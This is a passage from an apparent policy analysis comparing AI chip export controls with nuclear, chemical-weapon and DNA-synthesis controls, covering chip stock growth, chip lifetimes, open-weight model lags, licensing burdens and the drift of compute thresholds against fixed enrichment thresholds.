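The last row uses an Epoch index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Newer chips have improved more on this index than on arithmetic speed alone, so a buyer with old chips falls behind faster if it wants to run many AI agents.

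Stockpiling chips before a cut-off helps little at these rates. With 2.6-fold annual growth, doubling its stock gains a buyer less than nine months, and to keep its full share for two years it would need almost seven times as many chips as it had. Stockpiling lithography machines helps more because they can keep producing new chips. Controlling chips without also controlling the tools that make them therefore leaves the buyer a way to keep expanding its stock.

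China is still adding AI chips, so it has not been cut off in this sense. Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there. If China stopped adding chips and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a 10% share would fall to 1.5% in two years.

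But to keep its share at 2.6-fold annual growth, China would have to add chips each year with 1.6 times the computing power of all those it already has. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies China had about two million and would need some 3.2 million more in 2026. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of its leading chips that year, which would supply less than a fifth of this, and each is slower than an H100. The rest would have to come from other Chinese chips, legal imports and smuggling.

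Epoch notes that spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and that rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, a buyer cut off today would still have 44% of its former share after two years, so the control would have to last much longer to have the same effect.

### How long chips last

Retirements hardly change the worldwide figures. If every chip served exactly L years and growth were g-fold a year, the share less than a year old would be (1 − 1/g) ÷ (1 − 1/gᴸ). With 2.6-fold growth and a four-year life, that is 63%, compared with 62% when retirements are ignored. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals for the same reason. Retirements matter more to an excluded buyer, who cannot replace the chips that fail.

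Estimates of the failure rate differ widely, even for the same machine. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing power is lost each year. It bases this on graphics processors (GPUs) in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of failures on Titan, counts first failures of the two main kinds in only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or 22%. Late replacements had less time to fail, but 22% is still low if the GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average. That average may cover only the GPUs that failed.

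In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads Titan's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine still worked after three years. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do five to six years of intensive work and then several more years of lighter work. Today's AI chips draw far more power than Titan's did and may fail sooner, so this evidence doesn't establish how long they will last.

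Investors are debating a separate question, which is how long chips stay worth running. Fortune (2026) reports that the large cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years, while the National Law Review reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic. The shorter figure matters little for a buyer cut off from new chips. A cloud company scraps a working A100 because the same electricity would do more on a newer chip, but a buyer who cannot get the newer chip has good reason to keep the old one.

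The same caution applies to how long developers use a chip for frontier training. For five chip designs released since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last top-ten model trained on it. Those developers could usually buy better chips, and a developer barred from buying them might keep using older ones for longer.

If 30% of a buyer's chips failed each year, it would have about half of them left after two years. With the total stock of chips growing 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall to 7% of its former level, compared with 13% if 5% of its chips failed each year and 15% if none did. The buyer's share would fall sharply at either failure rate, but the rate would make a large difference to what it could still do. After five years, it would have 17% of its chips at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one.

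### Relative and absolute capability

After a chip cut-off, a developer's capability relative to the leaders falls as fast as the leaders grow, but its absolute capability falls only as fast as its existing chips wear out. Its absolute capability may even increase as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if the developer kept up with new methods, its chips would do the work of eight times as many after two years.

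With nuclear weapons, absolute capability matters most, because the amount of material needed for one bomb does not grow. North Korea had 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, a tiny fraction of the more than 90 tons the United States held, but the damage one North Korean bomb would do to a city does not depend on that ratio.

AI involves both kinds of capability. A government that wants to stay ahead of China in military technology or research cares about relative capability, and a cut-off can help it do so even if China's existing chips keep running. The number of chips also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, however good the weights are. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen today will be just as useful for that when better models exist. Cyberattacks are in between, since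 defenders with better models can fix the weaknesses that an older model would find, though only if they install the fixes in time.

### How soon a capability is free to copy

An excluded buyer may not need to train a model, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, on its index of general capability, the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at three months.

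The lag appears longer for cyberattack skills. In mid-2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four-month figure would still leave the lag well under a year.

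A chip cut-off works more slowly than this. With 2.6-fold annual growth, a buyer still has 62% of its former share after six months, and by then it can probably download a model about as good as the best one available when the cut-off began. Some downloadable models are already dangerous. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

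Running such a model takes few chips compared with training it. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Stricter chip controls could still lengthen the lag, because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which need chips to train new models. Developers could also stop publishing weights. In either case, people would keep the weights they have already downloaded.

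## How much legitimate demand a control must let through

A chip cut-off takes a year or two to have most of its effect. Throughout that time, the government has to keep refusing sales, while suppliers lose revenue and honest customers fill in forms. The government can sustain the control if the burden of checking and refusing legitimate purchases stays small compared with the harm the control prevents.

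Suppose legitimate buyers attempt N purchases a year. Each check costs c, the control blocks a share f of the purchases, and each blocked purchase costs the buyer and seller d. The yearly cost is then:

N × (c + f × d)

The total loss from blocking legitimate purchases stays low if there are few purchases, or if harmful orders look so unusual that officials rarely block a legitimate one. It also stays low if blocked buyers can use a safer form of the input, because the loss per blocked purchase, d, is then small. The total is high when harmful and legitimate users want the same thing in large amounts. It includes losses from purchases a government blocks on purpose. A DNA company turns away honest customers only by mistake, but American chip rules restrict sales to Chinese companies as a group, and many of those companies want chips for ordinary business.

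The table gives rough figures for each input. The figure for AI chips comes from NVIDIA's results for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026.

| Input | Legitimate demand | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment for power reactors | About 50 million SWU a year, worth about $10 billion at recent spot prices | Operators of some 400 reactors |
| Highly enriched uranium for civilian reactors | Fuel for 74 research reactors in 2016 | Laboratories and universities |
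| Chemicals on Schedule 1 | At most one metric ton per country, by treaty | A few research and defense laboratories |
| Phosphorus trichloride, on Schedule 3 | More than 300,000 metric tons a year | Makers of herbicides and flame retardants |
| Synthetic DNA | $313 million in fiscal 2024 for Twist Bioscience, a leading supplier, including some other products | Thousands of laboratories |
| AI chips and related equipment | $107.6 billion in one quarter for NVIDIA alone | Cloud companies and AI developers |

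NVIDIA earns as much from data centers in eight or nine days as the world's power companies spend on enrichment in a year.

### Uranium fuel and its safer form

Export officials can know every buyer of reactor fuel by name. Nearly all of these buyers want uranium enriched to 3–5%, so an order for bomb-grade material would stand out.

Research reactors were harder to deal with because many ran on uranium enriched to about 93%, which is also what a bomb maker wants. In 1978 the United States began a program to convert them to fuel enriched to just under 20%. At that enrichment, a fuel plate of the same size needs nearly five times as much uranium (93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7) to contain the same amount of uranium-235. Engineers developed denser fuels, and in 1988 US regulators approved a uranium silicide fuel that suited many of the reactors. From 1992, US law allowed exports of highly enriched fuel only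 to operators who had no suitable low-enriched fuel and promised to switch when one became available. By the early 2020s, more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants had converted or shut down. Some high-performance reactors still have not converted because they need even denser fuel.

Producers of medical isotopes irradiated highly enriched uranium to make a material that hospitals use in millions of scans a year. In 2005, after warning that patients might go without, they won an exemption from the export law. Congress voted in 2012 to phase the exemption out, and by 2023 the major producers had all switched to low-enriched uranium. An industry with sympathetic customers can evidently weaken a control even when its sales are tiny, though in this case a safer substitute eventually removed the reason for the exemption.

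AI chips have no close equivalent of low-enriched fuel. Nobody can make a bomb from reactor fuel without enriching it further, but a developer can train the same model on slower chips if it has enough of them. The slower chips NVIDIA designed for China were therefore a much weaker safeguard than low-enriched fuel.

### Precursors and DNA orders

The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-ton limit on Schedule 1 chemicals inconveniences almost nobody. Phosphorus trichloride, however, is used to make common herbicides as well as nerve agents. Iraq bought more than 1,000 tons of various precursors through intermediaries, an amount equal to about 0.3% of a year's output of phosphorus trichloride. Officials could not detect a diversion of that size by watching national totals.

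The Chemical Weapons Convention accommodates heavy legitimate demand by placing few requirements on the bulk trade. Members declare some 5,000 industrial sites and inspectors make about 240 visits a year, so the average plant would wait about 20 years for a visit, although inspectors go to riskier plants more often. The chemical industry has accepted these rules since 1997. The control has lasted despite the heavy demand, but governments limited political opposition to it by making it weak.

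DNA orders are numerous too, but software can screen them cheaply. Published figures are scarce, but companies have reported flagging a few percent of gene orders for a human check. Most of those orders prove harmless, often because a dangerous microbe shares genes with harmless relatives. Most customers therefore notice no delay. A chip order contains no sequence to screen, and the same servers can recommend videos, design drugs or train a dangerous model.

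### NVIDIA's sales with and without China

NVIDIA's total revenue for the October quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-center computing in China. Much of this money comes from a few American companies. The *Financial Times* calculated after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Part of that spending is for buildings and power equipment.

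The next table shows sales to China under the controls. It combines NVIDIA's filings, including its annual report for fiscal 2026, with figures from The Decoder and from Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). The H20 and H200 are both NVIDIA Hopper chips.

| Date | American decision or NVIDIA's action | Effect on NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | License required for the H20 | $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments; $2.5 billion of planned shipments forgone that quarter |
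| August 2025 | First H20 licenses | About $60 million in sales |
| February 2026 | First H200 licenses | $0.4 billion charge; in the July quarter, shipments below 1% of data-center revenue |
| August–October 2026 | Licensed sales continue | $2.4 billion in sales, about 2% of data-center revenue |
| November 2026 | NVIDIA announces that it has stopped shipping | No such sales in its forecast |

Nvidia's main complaint is about sales the controls kept it from making. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion to the company that year if it were free to sell competitive products there. His estimate can't be checked, and he was arguing for looser rules. Nvidia's rival AMD estimated that the April 2025 restrictions would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year.

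NVIDIA (2026) told investors in its filing for the July 2026 quarter that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market. Yet $7.9 billion of its revenue that quarter, about 8%, came from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong. NVIDIA can sell these customers uncontrolled products such as gaming cards, and the final users may be in other countries.

### Whether demand wears the controls down

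Critics expect demand on this scale to make the controls short-lived. A supplier that loses billions of dollars has the motive and the money to lobby against them. Its lost orders go to Chinese competitors, and as those improve, the control achieves less while the supplier still loses sales. Eventually the government decides that it is giving up a market for nothing. American presidents similarly relaxed limits on supercomputer exports repeatedly in the 1990s, as ordinary commercial computers became faster.

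NVIDIA makes this argument in its filing. It adds that its absence from China helps competitors challenge it worldwide, and that some customers outside China have redesigned their products without American chips to avoid the rules. Investors seemed to agree that competitors would benefit. Fortune (2025) reported that, around the time of NVIDIA's August 2025 results, shares in SMIC rose 10.4% and those of the Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon rose 15.7%. But share prices reflect investors' hopes and are weaker evidence than the number of chips these companies make.

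The events of 2025 support the claim about lobbying. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that President Trump decided that December to allow H200 sales after months of lobbying by Huang, who argued that keeping American companies out could benefit their Chinese competitors. A month later, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS defended the new policy by saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lobbying was probably not the only cause, since Trump changed course after meeting President Xi.

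The government also gave itself a financial interest in the sales. Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reports that Trump confirmed in August 2025 that NVIDIA would pay the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. H200s bound for China must pass through the United States for inspection and face a 25% tariff on entry.

But the chip industry was divided. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on scarce chips. NVIDIA opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final defense bill, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon had supported it. The largest legitimate buyers compete with Chinese companies for the same chips, so they can benefit from a control that keeps chips at home.

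Lost sales have also hurt less than the argument assumes. NVIDIA's quarterly data-center revenue grew by about $56 billion between October 2025 and October 2026, which is more than Huang's estimate of a whole year's sales to China. The company told investors in the July filing that it faced supply constraints, so it could probably sell other customers many of the chips that China did not get. If the boom ends, a supplier with unsold chips will want Chinese orders much more.

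Looser American rules did not bring the Chinese market back either. NVIDIA told investors that Beijing had restricted imports of both the H20 and the H200. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. If NVIDIA's $2.4 billion of sales had covered them all, the average price would have been an implausibly low $4,000, so either most of the chips were outside that total or the count is wrong. NVIDIA has not explained why it stopped shipping. Relaxing controls can recover lost sales only if the other country accepts the chips, and Beijing was encouraging its companies to buy Chinese ones.

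Washington then tightened the rules in November 2026, when NVIDIA's revenue was at a record high. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule. The timing may also have been partly chance, because Huang had resigned four days earlier over his personal conduct, leaving the industry without its most prominent lobbyist. The controls have lasted four years so far, but their strictness has changed from year to year, which weakens a policy that depends on an uninterrupted cut-off.

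### Licensing fewer buyers

Supporters of chip controls reply that licensing need not touch most of the demand, because a handful of buyers take most of the leading chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of NVIDIA's data-center revenue in the October quarter. Its growth rates imply that their share was about 69% a year earlier. The share fell less between the two July quarters, from 59% to 55%. Smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and governments are buying a growing share, so a licensing office would have more customers to check each year.

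But most large buyers are American and need no export license for chips they install at home. The government now exempts many of their foreign projects too. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for NVIDIA's data-center products worldwide. NVIDIA attacked the rule, and in May the new administration announced that it would withdraw it. The rule was never enforced. The November 2026 rule adds license requirements for only five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers with American headquarters are exempt there if the exporter reports the sale. This contrast supports narrow licensing, but the change of president may explain the earlier rule's withdrawal just as well, and the new rule has barely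 taken effect.

Another reply is that buyers who want a continuing supply will accept conditions. The 1992 export law used this leverage over research reactors, which needed regular fuel deliveries. A data-center company that wants to grow also has to keep buying chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already providing large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries must obtain a license within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports.

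Some evidence suggests that such pressure works on companies outside China. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's leading chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The same approach has failed with China. The United States attached several conditions to H200 sales, including checks on buyers and a cap on exports at half the quantity shipped to American customers. Beijing was unwilling to let its companies depend on the supply, so the threat of withholding it had little effect. Conditions therefore look useful for keeping third countries from passing on computing power, but much less useful for influencing China, the main target of the controls.

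The third reply is that only large clusters need control. The November 2026 rule partly adopts this idea by setting a remote-access threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, so a Chinese start-up renting a few dozen chips abroad is unaffected. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts people see online.

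The threshold exempts small users, but it still catches many ordinary businesses and allows serious training. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which 750 chips of the same speed could supply in about five months. Raising the threshold would exempt more legitimate customers but also allow larger training runs. Size alone cannot separate a dangerous project from a popular product, because companies also need large clusters to run models for millions of users. A size threshold reduces the number of buyers that officials have to check, but they must still decide on the largest sales, where suppliers have the most to gain from lobbying.

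## Hazard thresholds fixed by physics and compute thresholds that drift

A control that covers only some sales needs a threshold to separate them from the rest. A hazard threshold is based on whatever causes the harm, such as the share of uranium-235 in a piece of metal. A proxy threshold is based on something that usually accompanies the harm, such as the speed of a chip or, in DNA screening, the length of a sequence. Officials need to adjust a hazard threshold only if they set it in the wrong place, but a proxy threshold needs adjusting whenever its connection with the harm changes, which they may not notice.

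### The 20% line and the significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 as "direct-use" material, meaning that a state could make a bomb from it without enriching it further. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. One significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20% or more) and 75 kilograms for uranium below 20%.

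The line also determines how quickly inspectors aim to notice a theft or diversion, which is within about a month for fresh highly enriched uranium and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

### How much work is left at each enrichment

The effort of enrichment follows from a formula that physicists worked out in the 1940s. A plant takes in a mass F of feed and separates it into a product P and a waste stream W, called tails. If the shares of uranium-235 in the three are f, p and w, then conservation of mass gives

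F/P = (p − w) / (f − w)

Each stream has a value per kilogram that depends on its enrichment x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the tails, takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 separative work units (SWU), leaving 217 kilograms as tails. One significant quantity is 27.8 kilograms of metal at 90%, which takes about 5,400 SWU.

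The table shows how much of this work remains for a state that starts with enriched uranium. The figures are based on 0.3% tails and a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year.

| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed for one significant quantity at 90% | Share of work already done | SWU left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 | 13 months |
| 4%, typical reactor fuel | 670 kg | 66% | 1,810 | 19 weeks |
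| 10% | 257 kg | 83% | 920 | 10 weeks |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 510 | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 130 | 9 days |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because the plant processes tons of uranium at the start and only a few dozen kilograms at the end. A state with uranium to spare could enrich even faster by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, though rearranging the centrifuges for higher enrichment also takes time.

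Iran has used most of this range. It began enriching to 20% in 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and went to 60% in 2021. The 2015 agreement with Iran, which no longer applies, limited enrichment to 3.67%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). It also capped the stockpile at about 200 kilograms of uranium, roughly a quarter of the amount needed for one significant quantity at that enrichment. The table may explain why the negotiators evidently did not think that staying below 20% was enough.

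The latest IAEA figures, from a report of November 13, 2026, put Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Inspectors cannot verify either amount, and both date from before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. If all the highly enriched uranium is at 60%, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports a similar estimate from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, who said there is enough material for as many as 10 bombs.

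About 6,000 kilograms of the rest was enriched to at most 5%, according to the IAEA's 2025 breakdown. If all of it were at 5%, it would be enough for another 11 significant quantities, but each would take about 12 times as much further enrichment work as one made from the 60% material. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the country still has a plant that could enrich either material further.

### The dispute over fuel just under 20%

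Several companies want to build reactors that run on high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10% and 20% uranium-235. Most designers favor 19.75%, just below the 20% threshold. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that this threshold is too high because uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon.

Part of their case is historical. In 1954 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied how useful different enrichments of uranium would be for a bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10% was unusable in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% could be used in large enough amounts. It still allowed exports up to 20% if the amounts were too small for a weapon, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more. Later American security rules exempted any quantity below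 20%. The reasons for dropping the condition are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the condition seemed unimportant when only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts. Some of the new power reactors, however, would hold tons of it.

High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) currently never gets the strictest level of protection, however much of it is in one place. One proposal is to limit power-reactor fuel to 10–12% enrichment, or else to guard larger amounts of HALEU as strictly as bomb-grade uranium.

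In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) object that Kemp and colleagues estimate explosive power with a formula derived for much more highly enriched material. The formula would also predict a large explosion from uranium enriched to 6%, although Kemp and colleagues themselves regard the mass needed at that enrichment as prohibitive. Cosgrove and Read also think the article neglects the drawbacks of a lower limit. Some small reactors would no longer be viable, and fast-neutron reactors would have to be abandoned or use plutonium, which would be little better.

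The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied that research reactors have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that any change should be made with the IAEA. This record is reassuring about inspections, but it is weak evidence about reactors that hold far more fuel. The society had a stronger objection to *Science* highlighting a warning that countries with HALEU could be only days from a bomb. The warning is true only if they can use the material without enriching it further. If they first have to enrich it to 90%, they need a plant, and the one in the table would take about five weeks.

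Outsiders cannot settle the technical question because most of the relevant studies are secret. Hruby (2025), then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that the risk depends on the reactor type and the fuel's quantity and form, as well as its enrichment. Her agency was planning to commission a study from the National Academies.

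American regulators have since moved toward the critics' position on protecting HALEU, but not on the threshold itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed security rules in June 2026 that would mostly reduce the burden on industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes the proposal but supports one provision, which would strengthen protection of HALEU against theft. Edwin Lyman, who works for that group and co-wrote the *Science* article, proposed a specific limit in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025). He recommends top-level protection for amounts containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kilograms of fuel enriched to 19.75%.

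A change would be easier now, while few of these reactors exist. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that estimates of HALEU demand vary and that supply may fall short of near-term needs.

The 20% threshold for uranium enrichment is a convention. Physics fixes a lower point, at around 6%, below which uranium cannot sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Above that point, the mass required falls steadily as enrichment rises, and officials had to choose where the material became practical to use in a bomb. Their choice also depended on what reactors cost and how much fuel was in circulation. The practical limit can move a little because, as Kemp and colleagues note, computational tools for weapon design have spread.

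But the physics of enrichment does not change. Uranium enriched to 19.75% has the same critical mass as it had in 1954, and producing a kilogram of 90% uranium still takes 193 SWU with the same feed and tails assays. If the threshold is wrong, it has been wrong by about the same amount for 70 years, and governments could correct it with a single revision.

### Supercomputer limits in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American officials required a license to export computers faster than a fixed limit, which depended on the destination. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They worried that buyers might use the machines to design nuclear weapons or break codes.

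In 1995, the Clinton administration set limits of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. The table shows the military limit, which also applied to civilian buyers from August 2000.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
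| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, equivalent to doubling about once a year, but the increases were uneven. Officials left it unchanged for almost four years while chips got faster. By 1999 the rules covered ordinary office equipment, and an Apple advertisement showed the Power Mac G4 desktop surrounded by tanks. The government then raised the limit five times in 30 months, although a law Congress passed in 1997 required a six-month wait before some increases took effect.

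The limit rose 95-fold between 1995 and 2002 because officials could no longer control slower machines, which manufacturers sold by the million and buyers could link together. The computing needed to simulate a nuclear weapon had not grown to match. In a 1995 study for the government, Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford had explained that a limit makes sense only if it is above the speed of computers too common to control and below the speed that the dangerous applications require. As common computers improve, the gap between the two narrows and may close, as it did for many applications.

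In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the measure itself with "adjusted peak performance", which counted arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and gave more weight to the processors traditionally used in supercomputers. The new measure suited the machines of the time better, but it was still a proxy, and later administrations raised its limit as well.

### Total processing performance

The chip controls of 2022 use a measure now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. If the chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

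NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from lowering or inflating the score simply by changing the precision.

The main control starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with a further test for smaller chips. That limit was set just below the score of NVIDIA's A100, the leading chip on sale when the 2022 rules were drafted, which is 4,992 (312 teraflops × 16 bits). The newer B200 scores 36,000. In 2022 the control applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips, so NVIDIA's versions for China, such as the H800, were exempt because their links were slower.

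TPP is several steps away from any harm. BIS justified its controls partly on the ground that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced weapons systems. TPP describes the chip, but not how many chips a buyer has, how efficiently the buyer trains models or what the finished model can do. The remote-access rule of November 2026 accounts for the number of chips by adding them up, to a total of 12 million TPP.

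Compute thresholds already show signs of rising as they did in the 1990s. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 figure, if their memory bandwidth is also below a limit. The parallel is incomplete because exporters still need a license.

### Training thresholds in law

Lawmakers who regulate models set thresholds by the total number of operations used in training. The rules in the table determine which developers have extra duties, and none of them restricts who may buy chips.

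| Rule | Threshold | Status in November 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties in force since August 2025, enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Report serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
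| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training and safety tests to the government |

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 20,000 H100s about five months at a typical 40% of their peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million.

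Nothing in particular changes about a model when its training compute reaches 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about half the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, so in early 2023 it would have covered only the one or two strongest models. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above it.

### How fast the connection changes

Suppose that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e each year. (Here e is a number to be estimated, unrelated to the mathematical constant 2.718.) A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will then take

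10^26 / e^t

after t years. If e is 3, three years of progress divide the requirement by 27, to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The capability that a lawmaker had in mind is by then well below even the EU's threshold.

Estimates of e differ a good deal.

| Estimate | Value of e | FLOP needed after 3 years, starting from 10^26 | Years until the need falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), gains they could trace in small models | At most about 1.5 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
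| Hernandez and Brown (2020), image recognition | 1.7 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), language models | 2.8 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 |
| Amodei (2025), a guess for current models | 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of their range | 5.3 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 |

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic and supports chip controls, gave his figure in an essay without a calculation. The other figures come from data or experiments. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models and could account for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold gain. They found that much of the difference came from the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so progress may have been slow for someone with a few chips and fast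 for a developer with thousands, in which case no single value of e describes both.

DeepSeek's V3, a well-documented model, gives a rough check. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 came out in December 2024, 21 months after the original GPT-4, and did better on most standard tests with about a sixth of the compute. That implies an e of at least 2.9. V3 was also below the EU's threshold. But in the later stages of training, DeepSeek used answers from another of its models, a technique called distillation, and the total doesn't include the compute spent on that other model.

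At the same time, the largest training runs have grown four- to five-fold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, while models with the capabilities that first caused concern fall below it. Enrichment thresholds do not drift in this way, because although a skilled bomb designer can use less uranium than a beginner, the saving does not compound each year.

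### Ways to keep a compute threshold useful

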